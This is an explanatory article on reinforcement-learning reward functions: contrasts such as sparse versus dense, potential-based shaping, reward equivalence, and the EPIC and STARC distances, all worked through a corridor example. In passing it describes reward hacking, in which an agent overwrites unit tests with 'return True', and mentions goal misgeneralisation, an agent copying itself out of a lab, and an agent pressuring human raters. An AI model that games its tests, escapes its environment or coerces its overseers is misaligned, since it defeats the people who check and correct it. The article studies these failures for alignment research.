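# How reward functions differ, and which differences matter for AI alignment

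## What is a reward function, and what can differ between two of them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The program is called the agent, and the world it acts in, such as a physics simulator, a board game or a text conversation, is called the environment. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each step of the agent's behaviour or to a whole course of it. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) credit the method with the Go program AlphaGo, OpenAI's instruction-following language model InstructGPT, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

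Training pushes an agent toward whatever scores well, so the agent's behavior depends heavily on how the designer sets the scores. Differences between reward functions therefore matter to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. The literature describes these differences with a few standard contrasts, such as sparse versus dense or fixed versus updated. Some of them affect what an agent ends up doing, while others mainly affect how long it takes to learn it, and it is hard to tell which are which from the names.

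### A corridor of four cells

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that moving left in cell 0 leaves it there. Reaching cell 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

The state is the situation at a given step, here the cell number, and an action is one of the moves open to the agent. Knox uses a similar grid in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, along with a board game in which the state is the configuration of the board and an action is a legal move. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin at every step".

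The return is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. In the corridor, γ is 0.9. An agent that walks straight to the end collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. An agent that turns back once needs five steps instead of three, and its return drops to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The reward doesn't depend on speed, so the shorter walk has a higher return only because of the discount.

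A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state onward. Under "always go right", the values of cells 0, 1 and 2 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Under the coin toss, they fall to about 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74 because the agent wastes steps. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, as is the case for "always go right" in this corridor.

Which policy is optimal depends on the reward function. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a taxonomy of reinforcement learning environments, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) separate the environment from the task. They define the environment as the states, the actions and the rules of movement, and the task as the reward function, the starting point, the discount and the stopping condition. The same environment can have any number of tasks. If the agent starts in cell 3 and receives a reward for reaching cell 0, the optimal policy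 reverses, although the walls and moves stay the same.

### How an agent learns from reward

At first the agent knows neither the optimal policy nor the correct values. Many methods keep an estimate of each state's value and, after every step, move it toward the reward just received plus 0.9 times the estimate for the next state. If all the estimates start at 0 and each update moves the estimate all the way to this target, the first straight walk to the end raises the estimate for cell 2 to 1. The second raises cell 1's to 0.9, and the third raises cell 0's to 0.81. Other methods don't use these estimates and instead make actions more likely when a high return followed them. Either way, the agent goes through a sequence of policies, called the learning trajectory, and collects new experience under each one. An agent that never reaches cell 3 receives only zero rewards, so it has nothing to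 learn from.

For many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply to a customer, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. In training from human feedback, annotators instead compare two outputs and mark the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model that gives the preferred outputs higher totals, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on the model's scores. The usual fitting rule, which Yu and colleagues set out, takes the probability that a person prefers A to B to be exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))), where R is the total the model assigns. If A's total is one point higher than B's, the probability that a person prefers A is about 73%.

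Where a correct answer exists, a fixed check can replace human judgement. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or a formal solver verifies the proof. Yu and colleagues call these "golden rewards", though they are now more often called verifiable rewards. For software, the check can be unit tests, which are short programs that test whether a piece of code returns the right results.

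Training on any of these rewards can fail in two different ways. One is reward hacking, in which the agent scores high on the reward in a way the reward's designer did not want. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, a collection of ideas about rewards for future AI systems, gives the example of a reward that grants points for passing unit tests, where the agent can overwrite the tests with "return True". The fault is in the reward function, which rewards the wrong thing.

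Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the reward only in training. This can happen even if the reward function is faultless. Byrnes attributes the problem to the way many agents plan. They receive the reward only after carrying out a plan, so they use a learned value function to rate plans beforehand. Training makes the value function approximate the reward, but the approximation can fail in unfamiliar situations. For some plans, such as an agent copying itself out of a laboratory, a correction after the agent has acted comes too late.

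### Reward, goal and utility

The fact that a reward function rewards X doesn't show that the agent wants X, because the reward function is part of the training procedure, and any goals the agent has are a product of that training. In the corridor, an agent that has learned to go right might be heading for cell 3 or for the right-hand wall, or it might have no destination and just a habit of moving right. All three would earn the same reward in training. If we then switch off learning, put the agent in cell 2 and move the reward to cell 0, the agent may well walk right as before and collect nothing.

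Byrnes illustrates the gap with people. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with a built-in reward function, a view that is contested among neuroscientists. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they foresee the addiction. Taking it would be rewarding, but their learned value function rates the plan as bad, and the value function determines what they do. Some also take a medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their reward function. A programmer who had written that reward function and expected it to determine what the system would pursue could no longer predict the system. A reply in the comments on *Reward Function Design* likewise treats designing a reward function and designing an AI's motivations as separate jobs.

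In decision theory, a utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to what the agent would rather have. An observer usually has to infer it, which can be difficult. Byrnes retells an example of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, in which a restaurant customer pays a cent to swap pineapple pizza for mushroom, another cent to swap back, and so on. If the customer cares only about which pizza arrives in the end, this wastes money. If the customer enjoys making the waiter run, the money buys something they want. The behaviour fits a utility function over whole histories well, but fits one over final outcomes badly. The rule that defines a reward function doesn't have to be inferred, because it is in the training code (or, for a reward model, in a file of fitted numbers). An ideal agent that only maximised expected return would have the return as its utility function, but whether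 a trained agent comes close to that is an empirical question.

### Six contrasts and the questions behind them

*Sparse or dense* describes when the agent receives reward. The corridor reward is sparse because it is given only once, at the end. A reward equal to minus the distance from cell 3, given at every step, would be dense. In practice, people use "sparse" more loosely. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation, and calls its reward "sparse" even though it gives −1 at every step and +100 on arrival. The −1 is the same whether the last move was good or bad, and most people seem to call a reward sparse when it lacks this information.

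A reward is *shaped or unshaped* only in relation to another reward. A shaping reward is extra reward added to guide learning toward a task that another reward defines. It is usually meant to give the learner reward earlier.

Two of the contrasts concern the reward function's inputs. A *Markovian* reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Suppose the agent got a reward in cell 3 only if it had been in cell 1 at least twice. This reward would be *history-dependent*, because the cell number doesn't record earlier visits. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) describes Markovian rewards as the standard in the field and proves that there are tasks no Markovian reward can express. An *intrinsic* reward depends on the agent's own state of learning or knowledge, while an *extrinsic* one depends on the task. The best-known intrinsic reward is curiosity. One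 version counts visits and gives more reward for states the agent has seldom seen, and another rewards errors in the agent's predictions of what happens next. Designers often combine intrinsic and extrinsic rewards in a weighted sum.

The *hand-coded or learned* distinction concerns who supplies the rule. *R^2E* (2026), a study of automated reward design on simulated robot tasks, illustrates that this is unrelated to the timing of rewards. Its baselines include a sparse success signal, dense rewards that the benchmarks' researchers wrote, and dense rewards that a language model wrote from a task description. The last two are equally dense despite having different authors. Reward code from a language model also doesn't fit neatly into either category, because no person wrote it and nobody fitted it to comparisons or demonstrations.

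A reward function is *fixed* if its rule stays the same throughout training and *updated* if the rule changes. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against confusing a reward whose rule is revised with one whose value varies only because the state does. The corridor's reward is 0 in one place and 1 in another, but its rule is fixed.

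Five familiar rewards, placed on every axis, look like this:

| Reward | Sparse or dense | Shaped or unshaped | Hand-coded or learned | Markovian or history-dependent | Extrinsic or intrinsic | Fixed or updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess win | Sparse | Unshaped | Hand-coded | Markovian | Extrinsic | Fixed |
| Robot's distance bonus | Dense | Shaped, on top of a reward for success | Hand-coded | Markovian | Extrinsic | Fixed |
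| Reward model trained on human preferences | Sparse, if it scores finished replies | Unshaped | Learned | Markovian, if the state holds the whole text | Extrinsic | Fixed, unless engineers refit it |
| Unit tests for code | Sparse | Unshaped | Hand-coded | Markovian, if the state holds the whole program | Extrinsic | Fixed |
| Curiosity bonus | Dense | Shaped, when added to a task reward | Hand-coded formula, often over a learned predictor | History-dependent | Intrinsic | Updated as the agent learns |

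Some entries depend on what the state includes. Checkmate is visible on the board, so a chess win is Markovian, but a draw by repetition depends on earlier positions. A curiosity bonus based on visit counts looks history-dependent and updated if the state is only the agent's location, but it is a fixed, Markovian formula if the state also includes the counts. *RDA* (2026), another study of automated reward design, describes a typical form of the distance bonus. Its sparse reward is 1 for completing a robot task and 0 otherwise, and the hand-crafted alternative for one of its two benchmarks typically combines distance-based shaping with a bonus for success.

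Whether a reward is dense is a separate question from whether it is shaped, although in this table every dense reward is shaped and every sparse one is unshaped. The standard walking task that Yu and colleagues describe rewards the agent at each step for staying upright and moving forward, and penalizes effort. This reward is dense but unshaped, because it is the whole definition of the task. A chess program might also receive a small extra reward for each captured piece, which is shaping even though captures are infrequent enough to make it fairly sparse. *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a set of study notes, advises against rewarding captures because the program may take pieces even when doing so loses the game. It recommends +1, 0 and −1 for a win, a draw and a loss instead.

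### How published lists mix the questions

Luo and colleagues treat the first two contrasts as one. They sort rewards along two dimensions that they call orthogonal, "temporal density" and "source and structure". Under the first, they describe dense rewards as signals of distance or progress and add "reward shaping" in brackets. By that description, the walking task would count as shaped. The second dimension has three categories: a single number defined by the environment, a vector of several objectives such as speed and energy use, and a reward learned from people. These categories combine two independent properties, the number of objectives and who supplies them. Annotators can rate replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and an engineer can hand-code a vector as easily as a single number. The scheme includes intrinsic motivation only as a remedy for sparse rewards, not as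 a separate category.

The survey by Yu and colleagues classifies reward models by source (human or AI), mechanism (extrinsic or intrinsic) and the kind of feedback they are learned from (demonstrations, goals or preferences). Its summary table lists curiosity bonuses as "human, intrinsic", presumably because people devised the formulas, though no human judges anything while the agent explores. "Human" thus covers both the person who writes an equation and the annotator who compares two replies, who are likely to make rather different mistakes. The text includes a paragraph on rewards that engineers write by hand for a task, like the walking reward, but the table omits them. The distinction between sparse and dense rewards appears within the category for learning from goals, where a reward of 1 for reaching the goal is too sparse to learn from efficiently and is replaced by one based on the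 distance to it. Neither classification distinguishes rewards that stay fixed from those that change.

The lists are still useful for navigating the literature, which is their purpose. But a sentence such as "dense rewards are easier to hack" can combine two or three claims, about timing, shaping and who wrote the formula, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

### Three tests for a difference

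One can judge whether a difference between two reward functions matters by asking whether it changes the optimal policy, the learning trajectory, or the errors and incentives the reward creates.

The optimal-policy test compares two reward functions and, at least in a small problem, needs no training run. Doubling the reward in cell 3 leaves "always go right" optimal. If we instead add a bonus of 0.5 for every entry into cell 1, that policy is no longer optimal, because pacing between cells 0 and 1 forever earns 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, while walking straight to the end earns 1.31.

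Two rewards can share an optimal policy and still produce different agents, because real training stops after a finite time, often well short of the optimum. Bahrpeyma notes that a well-known theorem on shaping constrains the set of optimal policies but not the size or direction of any effect on learning in finite time. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, similarly lists two separate properties of a good reward: invariance, which means keeping the task's optimal policies, and informativeness, which means speeding the agent toward them. The crystal experiment illustrates the learning-trajectory test. The agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward than with the dense one but performed equally well by the end of training. Stopping halfway would have produced two agents of different quality. The comparison rests on five runs per reward, and equal performance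 at the end does not prove that the two rewards have the same optimal policy.

To identify a reward function's errors and incentives, we compare it with what its designer meant. A policy that overwrites the unit tests can be optimal under a unit-test reward, even though the designer did not intend this. A reward model may instead overrate replies that annotators happened to like. If live human feedback enters the reward, an agent could gain by putting pressure on the humans, and Byrnes gives the extreme example of kidnapping their families. The information used to compute the reward also matters, and Byrnes coined the term "behaviourist" for rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the outside world.

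This last test reveals reward hacking but generally not goal misgeneralisation, since the reward may contain no error. To find goal misgeneralisation, one has to examine the learning trajectory, meaning what the agent happened to experience and what it learned from that experience.

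## When do two different reward functions ask for the same behaviour?

The simplest way to compare two reward functions, adding up their differences move by move, doesn't show whether they favour the same behaviour. Raising the corridor's reward for reaching cell 3 from 1 to 1,000 produces a large total difference but, like the earlier doubling, leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. If the reward is instead 0.001 and we reverse its sign, it changes by only 0.002, but the straight walk goes from the best policy to the worst, and the agent does best by staying out of cell 3 forever.

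In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse asks how similar two goal specifications must be for an agent to safely maximise one in place of the other, how to quantify the difference between them, and whether the true reward falls smoothly or suddenly as that difference grows. Answering these questions requires first knowing which reward functions count as the same.

### Three changes and what they leave alone

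In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which results stay the same under different changes to a reward function. Three kinds of change matter most.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

Potential-based shaping gives every state a score, and adds to each step's reward the discounted score of the next state minus the score of the current one. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. Two rewards related by shaping can look very different. In the corridor, a reward of −1 for every step, including the last, is a scaled and shaped version of a reward of 1 for reaching cell 3. Multiplying the goal reward by 9, then shaping it with a score of 10 for cells 0, 1 and 2 and 0 for cell 3, gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1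 for an ordinary step and 9 + 0 − 10 = −1 for the last.

Redistribution over next states matters only where a move has a random outcome. Suppose the floor of cell 2 is slippery, and a step to the right reaches cell 3 half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in cell 2. A reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for slipping averages 0.5 per attempt, and so does a reward of −1 for arriving and 2 for slipping, so every policy has the same expected return under both.

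Whether these changes matter depends on what one wants to compute from the reward. One possibility is the Q-function, which gives the expected return from making a certain move in a certain state and then following a fixed policy. Another is a noisy policy, which is more likely to choose better moves. In the Boltzmann version, the probability of a move is proportional to exp(βA), where A is the move's value minus that of the best move available, and β sets how strongly the policy favours better moves. A third possibility is the set of optimal policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) adds a fourth, the ordering of all policies from best to worst. It cites a proof by Skalse and Alessandro Abate that two rewards give the same ordering exactly when some combination of the three changes turns one into the other.

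| Change to the reward | Q-function | Boltzmann policy | Ordering of all policies | Set of optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| Potential-based shaping | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
| Redistribution over next states | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Extra penalty on moves that were never optimal | Changes | Changes | Can change | Same |

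Shaping lowers the value of every move in a state by that state's score. This leaves the gaps between the moves' values unchanged, and the Boltzmann policy depends only on those gaps. Scaling does change the gaps. In cell 2, stepping left instead of right lowers the agent's return by 0.19 under the goal reward and by 1.71 under the step cost. With β at 1, a Boltzmann agent steps right about 55% of the time under the first and about 85% of the time under the second, while an agent that always makes the best move behaves identically under both. Scale also matters in training methods that add a bonus for randomness, because it determines how much the bonus counts relative to the reward.

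The last row covers a much larger family of changes. For example, if we subtract 1 from the reward for every step to the left, "always go right" is still the only optimal policy. But two bad policies that used to tie at a return of 0 now differ. Pushing against the wall in cell 0 forever has a return of −10, and pacing between cells 0 and 1 has a return of about −4.7. This matters only if the agent might end up with a suboptimal policy.

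### What data can and cannot settle

These equivalences also limit what anyone can learn about a reward from data. If an engineer infers a reward from a noisy expert's demonstrations, no amount of data will show which shaped version of the reward is the expert's, because they all predict the same demonstrations. This ambiguity is harmless if the engineer only wants an optimal policy for the same environment, and Skalse and colleagues find that most common kinds of data are good enough for that purpose.

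Comparisons between stretches of behaviour contain less information if the people making them never err. Error-free answers reveal only the order of preference, but if people err more often when two options are close in value, their error rates also show how close the options are. The order alone doesn't show whether a guaranteed middling outcome is better than a coin toss between the best and the worst, and in a random environment the optimal policy can depend on that. The advantage of noisy answers assumes unlimited data and errors that exactly follow the Boltzmann model, conditions that real annotators are unlikely to meet.

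Moving to a new environment causes more serious trouble. Suppose someone repairs the slippery floor. The reward of −1 for arriving and 2 for slipping, which was equivalent to the goal reward before the repair, now penalises the agent for reaching cell 3. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever a move's outcomes differ between the two environments, a reward that was equivalent in the old one can take any expected value in the new one. Demonstrations by an optimal or a Boltzmann expert can't rule such a reward out. Comparisons of actual runs could, since an annotator sees whether the agent slipped or arrived, but they don't determine the reward for steps that were impossible in training. The result applies only to rewards that depend on the next state, because a reward that depends only on the present state and the action can't be redistributed among a move's outcomes.

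### EPIC

Most learned rewards are neither equivalent to the intended one nor its opposite, so a yes-or-no test of equivalence isn't much use for judging them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between reward functions that ignores scaling and shaping. It was meant as an alternative to the usual check, which is to train an agent on the learned reward and watch what it does. A bad reward can pass that check. If a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent correctly goes to A. But if A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

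EPIC begins by standardising each reward R:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ are the present state, the action and the next state, S and S′ are states drawn at random, A is a random action, and E is the average over the draws. Shaping changes the reward of a step and the averages in the bracket by amounts that cancel, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same standardised form. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between two standardised rewards over a sample of steps and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

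Gleave and colleagues tried this on a simulated maze in which the agent has to get around a wall. Agents trained on the true reward had an average return of −5.19. Agents trained on two learned rewards, at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true one, had returns of −5.47 and −5.57 under the true reward. Agents trained on two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, had returns of about −27 and −31. The pattern held when they moved the wall.

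They also built a reward to defeat the method. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured on steps from a random policy and practically zero on steps from an expert, yet agents trained on it had returns of about −30. Only a sample that mixed random and expert behaviour revealed the problem, with a distance of 0.40. Measuring distance on ordinary behaviour would likewise miss a loophole in a reward model that such behaviour never reaches, so a low distance is only as reliable as the sample of steps used to measure it.

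The random draws also pair states that may never follow one another. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe and colleagues object that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. Their distance, DARD, uses the environment's transition rules to draw more realistic steps. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) keeps EPIC's basic requirements that a distance between rewards should ignore scaling, shifting and shaping.

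### STARC, with an example by hand

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also ignores redistribution over next states. It has three steps: standardise each reward to remove shaping and redistribution, divide the result by its overall size to remove scale, and measure the distance between what is left. One way to standardise is to pick any reference policy, compute its value function V under the reward, and replace the reward for each move with

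E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is now the state that the move leads to. The result is the gain or loss in return from making that one move and then going back to the reference policy.

The corridor is small enough that we can compare three rewards by hand, with "always go right" as the reference policy: the goal reward of 1, the step cost of −1, and the goal reward plus the earlier bonus of 0.5 for every entry into cell 1. Under the goal reward, cells 1 and 2 have values of 0.9 and 1, so stepping left in cell 2 comes to 0 − 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19. Under the step cost, they have values of −1.9 and −1, so the same move comes to −1 + 1 − 0.9 × 1.9 = −1.71. Every step to the right comes to 0 because the reference policy already makes it, which leaves three moves to compare.

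| Move | Goal reward | Step cost | Goal reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in cell 0 | −0.081 | −0.729 | −0.131 |
| Left in cell 1 | −0.171 | −1.539 | +0.279 |
| Left in cell 2 | −0.190 | −1.710 | +0.310 |

The second column is exactly 9 times the first. Dividing each column by the sum of its absolute values removes this difference in scale. The first two columns both become −0.18, −0.39 and −0.43, so the distance between the goal reward and the step cost is 0. The third becomes −0.18, +0.39 and +0.43, and adding up the absolute differences gives a distance of 1.64 from the goal reward. The maximum distance is 2, which is the distance between a reward and its exact opposite. A different reference policy would change the 1.64 but not the 0. Plain subtraction over the six moves puts the two in the wrong order, with a difference of 7 for the harmless step cost and only 1 for the bonus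 that keeps the agent out of cell 3.

Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds that link the distance to regret, which is the true return lost by following the wrong reward. Write J₁ for a policy's expected return under the true reward, R₁, and d for the distance from R₁ to the substitute, R₂. If R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as high as policy π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d.

The bracket is the gap between the best and worst available returns, and U is a constant that can depend on the environment but not on the two rewards. The bound covers any pair of policies, so it applies to an agent that improves its policy only slightly as well as to one that reaches the optimum. EPIC's bound covers only optimal policies. It also scales with the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies get nearly the same return. In that case, the bound allows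 a loss as large as the entire gap between those policies.

The second bound is a lower bound. For some pair of policies that R₂ ranks wrongly, the loss is at least another constant times the same gap times d. A large d therefore means that some change of policy counts as an improvement under R₂ but is damaging, though training may not find it. The theorems also don't guarantee that U is small, so a substantial loss may be possible even when d looks small.

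In tests on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Summing absolute values, as in the corridor example, raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Estimates are much rougher where exact calculation is impossible. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for the reversed reward was 1.7, and the others fell in between in the expected order. The sampled distances could therefore still rank the candidates, even though they were badly inflated.

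STARC's use of the environment's rules also has a drawback. In the slippery corridor, the reward for slipping and the goal reward are equivalent, so STARC puts them at distance 0. Someone who saw only that distance would have no warning of what happens after the repair. EPIC, which ignores the rules of movement, would give the two rewards a distance above 0. Skalse and colleagues reply that the distance can be computed with the rules of the environment where the agent will be used. That works if somebody knows those rules, or can at least sample from them, before deployment.

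### Form and meaning

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe these equivalences in linguistic terms. "A dog chased a cat" and "a cat was chased by a dog" have the same meaning in different forms. In their account, a reward function is also a form, and its meaning is the preferences over policies that it expresses. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Shaping changes the form but keeps the meaning. The corridor's goal reward and step penalty are two forms of one goal, even though the first is sparse and the second applies at every step.

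The scheme depends on what counts as meaning, and Abel and Ho aren't entirely consistent about this. They mostly use the ordering of policies, but they equate meaning with optimal behaviour when they discuss shaping. Shaping preserves both, so the inconsistency doesn't matter there. The charge for stepping left preserves optimal behaviour but not the ordering, so whether it changes the reward's meaning or only its form depends on the definition. Even doubling the reward, which preserves both, changes what a Boltzmann agent does.

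They also rate eleven languages for stating goals, including Markovian reward, by what each can express. Only two others get the same rating as Markovian reward: distributional reinforcement learning, which tracks the full spread of possible returns and not just the average, and first-order logic, which states a goal as a condition that the final state must meet. On this rating, replacing either with a Markovian reward changes only how the goal is written. The remaining eight can express more, so replacing one of them may change the goal itself. They include average reward without a discount, goals with hard constraints, goals that depend on risk, and temporal logic, which can require events to happen in a certain order. The ratings are coarse, and two languages that both express more than Markovian reward need not express the same things.

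A difference of form can still matter in practice. Markovian rewards suit dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it, and which many planning and learning algorithms depend on. Distributional methods yield the same preferences as ordinary ones once the agent averages over the spread, but they can help the agent generalise. In Abel and Ho's everyday example, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" are nearly the same goal, but the second is easier to plan for because thinking of one dish to cook is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

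### Agents that never reach the optimum

In the corridor, form alone can determine whether an agent learns anything. For example, an agent might update its estimates as in the earlier corridor example, but keep one for each move in each cell, rather than one per cell, and use the best estimate in the next cell. Every estimate starts at 0, and the agent always makes the move with the highest estimate, going left if there is a tie.

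Under the goal reward, the agent steps left into the wall and receives 0. Its estimates for left and right stay tied, so it keeps stepping left forever. Under the step cost, the first push against the wall lowers the estimate for left to −1, so going right now looks better. The estimate for each move it tries drops below 0, so it turns to moves it hasn't tried, and it reaches cell 3 on its ninth step. The STARC distance between these two rewards is 0. Engineers would normally add some random exploration, which would eventually free the first agent, but in a corridor of a thousand cells the training budget could easily run out first.

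Skalse and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in their paper on invariance. They suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ordering of all policies, not only the set of best ones, because practical algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy. That would detect the penalty for stepping left. It doesn't help the agent at the wall, because the goal reward and the step penalty already order every policy identically. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* also sets aside whether a trained agent ends up pursuing the goal its reward specifies, and Skalse concedes that this could be the bigger problem.

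## Does adding shaping rewards change what an agent ends up doing?

A designer might help an agent stuck against the wall in cell 0 find the goal in cell 3 by rewarding it for getting closer. Suppose the designer adds 0.5 for every entry into cell 2, the last cell before the goal. From cell 1, an agent that walks to the goal collects 0.5 and then 0.9 × 1, for a return of 1.4. An agent that shuttles between cells 1 and 2 forever collects about 2.63, the same as the agent that paced for the earlier bonus in cell 1. The best policy under the new bonus therefore never reaches the goal.

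Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal (quoted in Klassen's 2016 seminar slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). They rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal.

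### The shaping theorem

A penalty for riding away would have stopped the circling, provided it was large enough to cancel the reward for riding closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to set the two against each other in general. Their method is the potential-based shaping described earlier. If Φ(s) is the score of state s, called its potential, the extra reward for a step from s to s′ is

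F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their theorem is that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potentials are.

The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, shaping adds this to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The potential of every later state cancels in the same way, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the behaviour goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to 0 and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. This argument doesn't depend on how the environment works, so the theorem holds in every environment. Klassen notes that, because every return shifts equally, a nearly optimal policy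 under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original task.

In the corridor, we can use each cell's optimal value as its potential, which gives 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0, 1 and 2, and 0 for the goal. The table compares the result with the plain bonus.

| Step | Goal reward | With plain bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in cell 0 (into the wall) | 0 | 0 | −0.081 |
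| Right from cell 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left from cell 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 |
| Right from cell 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Left from cell 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Right from cell 2 (to the goal) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every step to the right now scores 0 and every other step scores below 0, so the agent can tell a good move from a bad one immediately, without waiting to see where it leads. The earlier agent that went left at every tie and never got away from the wall would reach cell 3 on its eighth step. (The three negative numbers also appeared in the STARC example, because STARC's standardisation amounts to shaping with a value function when moves have certain outcomes.)

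A designer who knew the optimal values would already have solved the task, so designers use a rough estimate, such as the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals completed. Ng and colleagues report that both kinds of potential can substantially shorten learning.

### A guarantee for every environment

Under the second half of the theorem, a bonus that lacks the potential form can still be harmless. If entering cell 2 earns 0.1 instead of 0.5, an agent in cell 2 gets 1 for finishing and only about 0.47 for turning back and shuttling forever, so walking to the goal is still optimal. Any bonus below about 0.21 is harmless in this corridor. But if the reward for reaching the goal is 0.4 instead of 1, the bonus of 0.1 keeps the agent shuttling.

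The second half shows that for any shaping reward without the potential form, there is some environment and task reward where adding it changes which policy is optimal. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* limits this claim with the words "unless further assumptions are made". A designer who knows both the environment and the task reward can make such assumptions and check a bonus directly, as we just did. The potential form is useful to designers who don't have that knowledge.

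Knowing part of how the environment works may not give a designer many more safe ways to shape rewards. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (*Calculus on MDPs*, 2022) consider a designer who knows which steps are possible, but not how likely they are or what the task reward is. They prove that potential-based shaping is still the only addition that is always safe, as long as different actions can lead to different outcomes wherever more than one outcome is possible. The corridor meets this condition because left and right lead to different cells, so knowing that the agent can't jump from cell 0 to cell 3 doesn't make the bonus of 0.1 safe. Stronger assumptions make other additions safe, and researchers have used some of these assumptions to recast novelty bonuses as safe shaping.

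### Where the episode ends

In the proof, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanished because the behaviour never stopped. Most training episodes do stop, and the agent's actions affect where and when. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. If the agent can reach either in one step from a state with a potential of 0, shaping makes the first worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ. The agent therefore prefers the end state with no reward whenever the discount γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

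Setting the potential of the end state to 0 solves this, because the shaping reward on the last step then cancels whatever the agent has gained from rising potentials. Leaving out that reward instead wouldn't work, because the same gap in potentials could occur one step earlier. When a time limit cuts an episode off in an ordinary state, that state also needs a potential of 0 in that episode, though it can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

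Even a potential that contains no guidance can make an agent avoid the goal if the designer forgets this rule. Suppose cells 0, 1 and 2 all have a potential of −10. Each step among them earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, so an agent that paces forever collects shaping rewards worth 10 in total. If the goal has a potential of 0, the final step earns 10, and the straight walk from cell 0 collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 10, which is also 10. The shaping rewards are equal, so the goal reward makes walking better. If the goal also has a potential of −10, the final step earns a shaping reward of only 1. The walk then returns 3.52 including the goal reward, which is less than the 10 from pacing.

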